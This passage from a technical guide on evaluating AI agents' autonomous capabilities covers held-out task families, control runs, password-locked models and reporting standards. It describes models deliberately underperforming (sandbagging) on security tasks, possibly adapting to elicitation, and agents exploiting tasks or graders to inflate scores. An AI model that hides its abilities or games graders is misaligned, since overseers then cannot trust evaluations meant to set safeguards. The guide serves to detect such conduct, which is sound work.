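The control has a serious weakness. A large gain by an older model doesn't show that training taught it much knowledge, because it may only have learned how to take the test. For example, a 2023 chat model might gain 20 points on an autonomy suite by learning to use the scaffold, while a 2026 agent that already knows the scaffold gains 5. An evaluator who expected hidden ability to produce a larger gain in the newer model would draw the wrong conclusion.

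A small model of the same generation that has also had agent training is therefore a better reference than an old one. It can still mislead, because a small model may lack the capacity to learn a skill that the larger one learns easily. The same training can also help one size of model and harm another, as it did in Xi and colleagues' study.

Later work suggests that equal practice mostly reveals differences that were already there. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured the agreement between each pair of benchmarks' model rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After fine-tuning, average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

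They also ranked the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, at 0.78 on average. The agreement would probably be weaker if fine-tuning had supplied most of the ability. For models with assistant training, which are closer to what an autonomy evaluator tests, the agreement was only 0.51.

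Train before test needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, while an autonomy suite may have a few dozen tasks in total. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe a version from March 2026 that needs no training set:

1. The model practises by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
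2. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times. Training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, so nobody has to supply the correct ones.

Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average on mathematics benchmarks, but this lead almost vanished after every model had the same two-stage practice. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. Some models kept their advantage, including one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. That training may have added ability that practice alone could not bring out.

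None of the three studies tested long agent tasks. The first two relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and Wang and Heckel used mathematics and clinical diagnosis. Wang and Heckel's method would be hard to adapt because it relies on a vote, which requires answers that a program can match. Two agents can correctly repair the same server by changing different files. The method also trains on the test questions, which an evaluator with held-out families is trying to avoid. When Wang and Heckel trained on half the questions of one benchmark and tested on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly the same, but both halves contained the same kinds of problem.

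### Training on unrelated agent tasks

For this control, the evaluator trains a second copy of the original model on tasks that use the same scaffold and tools but are unrelated to the held-out subjects. If the held-out families are about server repair and cryptography, the copy might train on sorting invoices or planning travel from a command line. The tasks should be about as long as those in the main training mix, and the copy should train for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a difference between the two copies could come from different amounts of training.

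If a model already knew how to repair servers but formatted commands badly or stopped too early, fine-tuning it on invoice sorting could fix those habits and raise its server repair score. If it didn't understand server faults, training on invoices wouldn't help much.

One result from the auditing exercise shows how large the general part can be. The testers trained a small reference model, which they knew was not hiding anything, on one worked example from a reasoning test, and its score on that test rose by 10 points. Training it on one worked example from a coding test raised its reasoning score by the same amount. The coding example is unlikely to have taught the model the reasoning test's content, so both examples probably showed it a better way to lay out its work.

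The same control could have shown how much of the gain in Zhuo and colleagues' software-repair model came from learning to use the scaffold.

A gain from training on unrelated tasks can still be new learning. Someone who learns to use a command line by sorting invoices gains a general skill that also helps with repairing servers. This is less of a problem for current frontier models, which have usually had a lot of command-line practice.

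When unrelated training produces no gain, the result is harder to interpret. One model in the auditing exercise hid its ability only on security challenges. Training it on an example from the reasoning test raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its security score. An evaluator could easily have concluded that the model didn't know how to solve the security challenges. Another model in the exercise underperformed on many kinds of task, and training it on one worked science question raised its security score by 17 points. Unrelated training therefore seems to expose broad underperformance much better than selective underperformance, which evaluators of dangerous abilities have most reason to fear. Unrelated training can also lower scores through interference, which can hide a general improvement.

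### Varying the amount of training data

A worked solution to one security challenge might show a model how to call its tools, but it doesn't describe the flaws in fifty other challenges. If training on that one solution greatly raises the model's score on the others, the model probably had most of the ability to solve them before the training.

The evaluator trains separate copies of the original model on, for example, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tasks. Each set should include the smaller ones and draw from the same mix of training families. The model repeats the smaller sets more times to keep the number of training steps about the same. The evaluator fixes the sizes in advance and reports every result, because reporting only the best would bring back the bias that comes from choosing the best checkpoint.

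Greenblatt and colleagues show what the curve can look like when a model is known to have the ability. Their models were good at writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU questions only when the prompt contained a password. On the first three tasks, which have long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, the model needed a few hundred examples. A slow rise is therefore weak evidence of new learning, at least for multiple choice, where each example carries little information and is easy to memorise. Agent tasks have long solutions, so they may behave more like the code and mathematics problems.

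A fast rise can also mislead. In the auditing exercise, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models to nearly 100 percent against a perfect opponent. The opponent always made the same moves, so a model could succeed by replaying the demonstrated game. This can happen in any agent environment that behaves the same way each time. Holding out families is a good defence because a memorised sequence of commands from one family will rarely solve a task in another.

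The small training sets also give noisy results. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on four correct answers after prompting it to underperform. Its MMLU score averaged 64 percent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, so a single run could have been very misleading. Supervised fine-tuning runs are short at the smallest training-set sizes, so it is practical to repeat them about five times with different tasks.

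The source of the data matters too. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its score on a mathematics benchmark differed by more than 16 points between datasets. If the larger training sets include a source that the smaller ones lack, a jump in the curve may come from that source rather than from the number of examples.

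### A model whose hidden ability is known

When training produces little or no gain, the evaluator needs to know whether the procedure could have brought out a hidden ability. Evaluators can check this with password-locked models, like those in the 2024 study, which are built to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to find.

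The evaluator runs the whole procedure on a password-locked model without using the password, with the same kind of family split and the same amount of training as for the real model. If the locked model scores 20 percent without the password and 60 percent with it, and training brings it to 50 percent, the procedure has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75 percent. A small gain on the real model is more reassuring if recovery is close to 100 percent. With 20 percent recovery, it would be very weak evidence that the real model has little hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues have published the models from their exercise, so evaluators don't need to make their own.

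In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used good demonstrations to recover nearly all the hidden performance on every task except explaining errors in code. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but it did badly when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. They also warned of a limit that bears directly on holding out families. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective.

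The 2025 auditing exercise confirmed both findings on larger models. One demonstration from the test always brought out the hidden ability, but training on other tests had no effect on the model that hid only its security skills. The second result is more worrying for evaluators who hold out task families, because a held-out gain of zero can mean that the model showed its full ability on all the training families and hid it only on the test.

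The same model also shows that the gain from training can be much larger than the ability someone hid. On 78 simple security challenges that the model had to solve with command-line tools, the password raised its score by 13 points. Training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 of those points can't have been ability that the password controlled. The demonstration may have fixed ordinary weaknesses, such as failed tool calls, or taught the model something new. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the testers trained for many passes and kept the copy that scored highest on the evaluation.

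Studies from 2026 disagree about how reliable fine-tuning is. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, which edits the model's internal activity as it runs, recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions and matched fine-tuning on every model. They also cite *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark in which only fine-tuning worked for hidden coding ability.

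Niyigaba and colleagues reported much weaker results from fine-tuning, which reached only 18 to 39 percent accuracy on two password-locked models. Simple prompting, which either showed the model five solved questions or started its reply with a phrase that committed it to answer correctly, reached 50 to 58 percent.

The number of examples may explain much of the disagreement. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparisons on other models. If they also used four here, that is far fewer than the few hundred that multiple choice required in 2024. The studies also used different models. Either way, fine-tuning may bring out less ability than prompting, so it is safer for evaluators to try both and use the higher score.

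These results also come mostly from short questions. The security challenges and tic-tac-toe required tools, but none of the studies includes anything like METR's 32-hour payment-records task. In the auditing exercise, the testers had 80 person-hours for the phase with fine-tuning and ran out of time before they could train on any task that used tools. They learned only afterwards that this training would probably have exposed the model that was hiding its security skills.

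Password-locked models may also be too easy to unlock. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms strategically might adapt to attempts at elicitation, which a password-locked model doesn't do. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Success on a password-locked model is therefore only limited evidence that a procedure would work on a model that underperforms strategically, though failure clearly shows that the procedure is inadequate.

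### When unrelated training gives most of the gain

Suppose four families in the 36-task suite are held out. The evaluator trains one copy of the model on the chosen mix (target training) and another for equally long on unrelated agent tasks. On the held-out families, the first copy improves by an average of 12 points and the second by 9.

| Held-out family | Gain after target training | Gain after unrelated training | Difference |
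|---|---|---|---|
| Server repair | 22 | 15 | +7 |
| Cryptography | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Data recovery | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Web services | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 12 | 9 | +3 |

The unrelated tasks contained nothing about servers or ciphers, so new knowledge of those subjects can't explain the 9 points. The model must already have known enough to solve more of the tasks, and training either removed an obstacle or improved a general skill such as managing a long session. The first explanation is more likely if the model had extensive agent training before the evaluation.

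The other 3 points could be knowledge the model gained from the target training, ability it had held back only in related subjects, or the effect of a training task that was too close to the test. They could also be noise, because the 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated across the four families as before, runs from about −4 to 10 points. Target training may have added nothing to the gain from unrelated practice, or it may account for most of the 12 points.

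That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, because a lucky run raises the scores in all four families together. If repeated runs on the same data typically vary by 3 points, the difference between two single runs varies by √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, even when the two kinds of training are equally good. Averaging three runs of each kind reduces this to 2.4 points. Tu and Tu's three copies differed by as much as 12 points, so 3 points may be too low.

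More runs can't make up for having only four families. If the differences between families stayed as variable as in the table, an evaluator would need about 18 held-out families for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Few autonomy suites could hold out that many.

If the stronger model really does gain more from training on the target tasks than on unrelated tasks, a weaker reference model could help explain why. If the weaker model also gains more from the target tasks, training on them is probably teaching something. If it gains equally from both, hidden ability in the stronger model becomes more plausible, though the weaker model may have been unable to learn the skill.

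To bound what an attacker could do, the evaluator can use the score after target training, whatever the 3 points consist of. For a claim about what the model could already do, the 9-point gain is the better starting figure, and the evaluator should treat the other 3 points as unexplained.

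## Reading the result and stating what it shows

After the final test, the evaluator has a held-in gain and a held-out gain, which are easier to interpret together. For example, if the held-out score did not change, it matters whether the model improved by 40 points on its training families or learned nothing there either.

| Held-in gain | Held-out gain | Likely reading | Rival reading | Next check |
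|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Training fixed a general weakness or taught a general skill | The held-out families are too close to the training families, or tasks leaked | Compare solution methods again, then test on a family by an outside author |
| High | Absent | The model learned the training families and little else | The held-out tasks are too hard to register an improvement | Score partial progress, or add easier versions of the tasks |
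| High | Negative | Specialising in the training families harmed other skills | A new habit hurts these families but helps elsewhere | Read the newly failed attempts |
| Low | High | The model lost a bad habit but had little room to improve on the training families | Leakage, answers found online, or luck | Read every newly solved attempt |
| Low | Absent | This kind of training brings out little | The training was too weak, or the model held back throughout | Run the same procedure on a password-locked model |
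| Low | Negative | The training damaged the model | Chance | Look for malformed commands, then retrain more gently |

The evaluator should define these labels before the test. "Absent" should mean that the interval rules out any gain large enough to matter, not just that it includes zero. In the earlier example, four families had an average gain of 9 points, with an interval from −8 to 26. That could fit any of the first three rows, so the evaluator should call a result like this inconclusive.

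What counts as "high" should depend on how much room the model had to improve. A model that goes from 92 to 96 percent has eliminated half its failures, while one that goes from 20 to 24 percent has eliminated only a twentieth.

A high held-out gain with a low held-in gain is the most suspicious result, because training normally helps most on the task families it covers. Unless the model was already close to the maximum score on the training families, a leak is a serious possibility.

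### METR's three kinds of failure

The evaluator has to read transcripts to see what changed in the agent's behaviour, because the two gains don't show it. METR's elicitation guidelines offer a way to sort the failures in those transcripts by what it would take to fix each one.

| Kind of failure | Effect of a fix | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Works on nearly all tasks | The agent waits for a confirmation that nobody will send | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
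| Real | No obvious fix exists | The agent loses track of its goal in a long session | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | Helps some tasks and harms others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Patch it like a spurious failure, or try to fix it on development tasks and accept what remains |

A bad habit is spurious if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it. It should also recur, mostly in the same direction. A little training could stop an agent from always underestimating how hard tasks are, but an agent that underestimates some and overestimates others has poor judgement, which METR would class as real. METR also counts all bugs in the agent, task or computing infrastructure as spurious.

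To explain a gain, an evaluator should patch the spurious failures of both the original and the trained model, and keep the raw scores too. Suppose the original model solves 30 percent of the held-out tasks, or 41 percent with patches, and the trained model solves 42 percent, or 44 percent with patches. The gain is 12 points without patches but only 3 with them, so most of the improvement came from removing failures that had little to do with ability.

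### Five failures, before and after training

The failures below are invented. In each case, the model failed a held-out task before training and solved it afterwards.

1. **Server repair.** The agent gets a "permission denied" message, writes instructions for a human administrator and stops. After training, it reruns the command with the administrator rights it already had. The failure was spurious and the fix would help on almost any task, so this gain is elicitation.

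2. **Data recovery.** The agent submits its first result without running the validation script supplied with the task. After training, it runs the script, finds an error and corrects it. This also looks like elicitation, but it depends on how the agent found the script. If it went straight to the folder where this author always puts the script, without reading the instructions, it had learned the layout of the suite. That would be coaching.

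3. **Cryptography.** The agent chooses an attack that can't work on the cipher. After training, it chooses the right one. This was a real failure, and the training either taught the attack or brought out knowledge the model already had. The evaluator should search the training solutions for the same attack. If it is there, the two tasks share a solution method and the family split has failed. If it isn't, control runs may help.

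4. **Web services.** The agent spends its whole budget testing one page. After training, it tests each page once and finishes. This is a trade-off, because the same quick testing now makes the agent miss an intermittent fault in a server-repair task that it used to solve. A suite with more intermittent faults could have shown a loss.

5. **Log analysis.** The agent writes the day before the month, but the grader accepts only the reverse, which the instructions don't mention. After training, it puts the month first. METR would call this a task bug and therefore spurious. However, the model has learned a quirk of the grader, so the gain is coaching. The evaluator should correct the task and score both versions of the model again.

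In the second and fifth cases, calling the original failure spurious isn't enough to interpret the gain. It also helps to ask whether the new behaviour would be useful on a task written by another author, with different files and a different grader. If so, the gain is probably elicitation, unless the training taught a new general skill.

The evaluator collects every held-out task whose result changed after fine-tuning, including those the model newly failed. Someone removes the labels showing which version produced each transcript, and two readers independently pick the mistake that mattered most in each failed attempt. Some results will have changed by chance, so the evaluator also runs the original model twice to see how many change without any training.

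### Later evidence on the categories

When METR published the scheme, it had not tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups, or whether they respond to fixes as it expected. Its later evaluation of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, provides a partial test. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs.

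METR then chose ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. It rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one did not have the fault, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Removing the first failure exposed another in three of the other six, where the agent began repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

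This result supports the view that some failures conceal an ability to do the task, but ten runs give only a rough success rate. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would extend from 12 to 74 percent. METR also chose a fault that it expected to be easy to patch. The low rescue rate is a reason to be careful about counting every spurious failure as a success, since the evaluator could instead correct the fault and continue the run.

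The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 security challenges. One model refused the task in about 30 percent of its attempts, mostly by typing refusals into the tool for submitting answers. Others decided a task was impossible, asked the user for help or kept repeating the same actions. These patterns differed so much between models that an evaluator can't reuse a list of failures from an earlier model. The institute borrowed METR's idea of a spurious failure, but could not tell from its data which problems a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed.

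None of this tests the most important prediction here, that training away a spurious failure in some task families also removes it in others. The transfer experiments described earlier gave mixed results.

### Warning signs of overfitting

METR's main warning sign is a development score well above the test score, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. For example, if the remaining failures in the development families involve difficult technical reasoning, but the agent still types broken commands in the held-out families, the tuning has probably fixed the commands only in the environments it covered.

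The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should compare each score with the original model's score on the same set. If the development score rises from 60 to 65 percent and the held-out score from 30 to 35, the 30-point gap existed before fine-tuning. It is much more worrying if the development score rises from 35 to 65 percent while the held-out score rises only from 30 to 35.

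If evaluators suspect overfitting, METR suggests testing a version of the agent that is less fitted to the development tasks. For a fine-tuned model, this could be an earlier checkpoint or a copy trained with settings that nobody tuned on the development families. If the less fitted version does better on the held-out tasks, the extra tuning has probably lowered the score. The evaluator should choose the less fitted version in advance and report both scores.

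Some of METR's other signs apply to single tasks or to the pattern across the suite:

- Scores on one task vary widely, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may earn most of the points.
- Success doesn't fall as tasks get harder. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses.
- Excluding or rerunning attempts lowers the total score considerably. METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation to make the model look less capable.

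Another useful check after fine-tuning is whether the model improved on the hard tasks in any family but not on the easy ones. A general improvement should usually help with both, so this pattern may mean the model learned those particular hard tasks.

### Is it legitimate to teach the test?

A criminal who wants an agent to break into a particular control system could build a replica and train a stolen model on it for months. For an evaluator estimating what such a person could achieve, training on the target task seems legitimate, and holding it out only makes the model look safer than it is.

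The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act, gives this argument some support. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the relevant appendix requires signatories to use elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, and lists fine-tuning as an example.

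The tasks in an autonomy suite are rarely the abilities the suite is meant to measure. Removing duplicates from METR's invented payment records is of no use to a criminal, but the task is in the suite because a model that can do it without special practice can probably do other long, careful data work. Fine-tuning on the suite's tasks weakens that connection. Even if models that score 60 percent without such training can usually manage the real job, a model fine-tuned to reach 60 percent may not.

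Both sides are right, but they are concerned with different scores. The argument for coaching is about how much a model improves when somebody trains it on the job they want done. The held-in score, which comes from new tasks in families the model has practised, is the best available estimate of that. The reply is about how well the model does on work it hasn't practised, which the held-out score measures. Reporting both scores lets readers choose the one that fits the threat they are assessing.

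Using the held-in score to estimate what an actor could do still means assuming that the actor can practise as effectively as the evaluator. The evaluator can train easily because the suite has automatic graders and dozens of similar tasks. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software has conditions close to these, because the code is public and a working exploit is easy to verify. Someone planning a single fraud against one bank probably doesn't, so the held-in score would overstate what that person could gain from training.

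Neither argument justifies scoring a model on tasks whose solutions it has seen. METR's guidelines treat stolen weights as a serious threat but still rule out training on solutions to the suite's tasks. An actor who trains on a replica gets a model that can handle the replica and possibly the original, whereas a model that has memorised the answers to a suite may be unable to handle either.

### Too little elicitation and too much coaching

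Too little elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. It cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that result was a lower bound. A developer who mistakes such a score for the model's limit may release the model with too few safeguards.

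Coaching usually overstates danger, so the developer may delay a useful model or restrict it unnecessarily, and people may take the next warning less seriously. Undetected cheating has a similar effect. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR left out successes that came from exploiting the task or its grader, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

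Fine-tuning can also hide a suite's weakness. If every model scores 95 percent after fine-tuning, including one that can't do much useful work alone, the tasks no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The evaluator needs better tasks but may not notice, because the scores look impressive and consistent.

Under-elicitation and coaching can cancel out in the average score while leaving the score for each family wrong. Suppose a model could solve half the tasks in both a hacking family and a data-cleaning family. The evaluator under-elicits it in hacking and measures 30 percent, then coaches it in data cleaning and measures 70 percent. The average is a correct 50 percent, but the hacking score, which matters most for security, is too low. The evaluator should therefore look for both errors in each family.

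Someone who is mainly worried about missing a danger may accept some coaching, but METR is stricter about adjustments that lower the score. It lets evaluators correct a spurious failure freely. To alter and rerun a task because of a suspicious success, they need either a clear bug or a new human trial showing that the task has become easier. Without this requirement, a developer could lower the score by dismissing successes.

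### What to report and what to ask

No single guideline covers fine-tuning on held-out task families, but several overlap enough to make a workable list. METR asks evaluators to read every test run with a less than perfect score, explain why the agent failed and discuss any warning signs. They should then make two declarations:

- They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.
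- Any safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements in elicitation, training or scale.

METR would ideally check these declarations by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing any forecast with what later agents achieve. An evaluator who fine-tunes should also declare that nobody used the held-out families for training or tuning.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, what they discarded and why they chose the final version. It also recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. The labels let a reviewer count how often anyone ran the held-out tasks. The network's document does not cover how to interpret the results.

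According to the network, the EU Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. One of the Code's examples of how to show internal validity is keeping test data out of training, for instance with a train–test split. The example doesn't mention task families, so an evaluator could separate the individual tasks and still have closely related ones in both the training and test sets.

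NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the guide's reporting practices, which include publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, releasing transcripts where possible and qualifying claims. The draft distinguishes two sources of uncertainty, variation between a model's answers and variation between test items. An autonomy evaluator also needs to account for variation between task families.

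The table combines these requirements with the checks from earlier sections.

| Item | What to report | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the score bounds an attacker, describes the model as shipped or compares models | Does the training match that purpose? |
| Families | Tasks in each family, grouping rule and doubtful pairs | Which families on opposite sides of the split are most alike? |
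| Split | The use of each family, how the evaluator chose it and when | Had anyone seen scores by then? |
| Training | Data sources, method, settings and cost | Could the assumed attacker do more? |
| What the evaluator tried | Every recipe, including abandoned ones | How many came before the reported one? |
| Looks at held-out scores | Date, person, model version and reason | What changed after each look? |
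| Gains | Scores before and after training in every family | Does one family supply most of the gain? |
| Intervals | Method, number of families and whether the claim covers new ones | Would a sign-flip test agree? |
| Control runs | Every result, including those that showed nothing | Which explanation could none of them rule out? |
| Failures | Cause of each failure, with all exclusions and reruns | How would the score change without them? |

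METR also describes how an outside reviewer can use the transcripts of failed test runs to check that each failure has an explanation and that the evaluator was entitled to leave it uncorrected. The reviewer mainly looks for spurious failures that had already appeared in the development families, because the evaluator should have fixed those.

Some details have to stay private. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes what evaluators can tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. For an autonomy suite, evaluators can usually publish the number of tasks and the gain in every family, while sharing the tasks, training data and transcripts privately with a trusted reviewer. Publishing only an average would hide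 information readers need and do little to protect the test.

### Two specimen conclusions

An evaluator could draw very different conclusions from the example in the previous section, in which gains of 22, 14, 10 and 2 points in four held-out families averaged 12. Suppose the average score rose from 30 to 42 percent and the held-in gain was 31 points. This conclusion is too strong:

> Fine-tuning raised the model's score by 12 points on unseen tasks. The model was therefore hiding autonomous abilities, and this evaluation has fully brought them out. It still fails most of the tasks, so it cannot yet do serious harm on its own.

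"Unseen tasks" could mean new tasks from the training families, which would be a much weaker test. "Hiding" implies that the model held back on purpose, and nothing in the results supports that. Nobody has shown that the abilities are "fully brought out", since a team with better training data might do much better. The last sentence presents failure in one suite as a general limit, although the suite may not include the kinds of work that could cause serious harm.

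The same results justify this conclusion:

The evaluators fine-tuned the model on six task families and tested it on four others, which they had kept out of all training and tuning. Average success in the four held-out families rose 12 points, from 30 to 42 percent, while success on new tasks from the training families rose 31 points. All four held-out families improved, by 2 to 22 points. With so few families, the 95 percent interval for the average gain in similar new families runs from −1 to 25 points. The same amount of training on unrelated agent tasks raised success by 9 points, so much of the improvement probably came from better general working habits or skills. The results do not show whether the model had those abilities before training. A team with more time or better data might raise the model's score above 42 percent.

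A developer can use the second version, though it is less satisfying to read. If the developer's policy required extra safeguards at 50 percent, for instance, a score of 42 percent from four families would be too close to treat the model as safely below the threshold. The developer could add the safeguards anyway or pay for more families before deciding. METR reached a similarly limited conclusion about OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. The model had not outperformed the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do.
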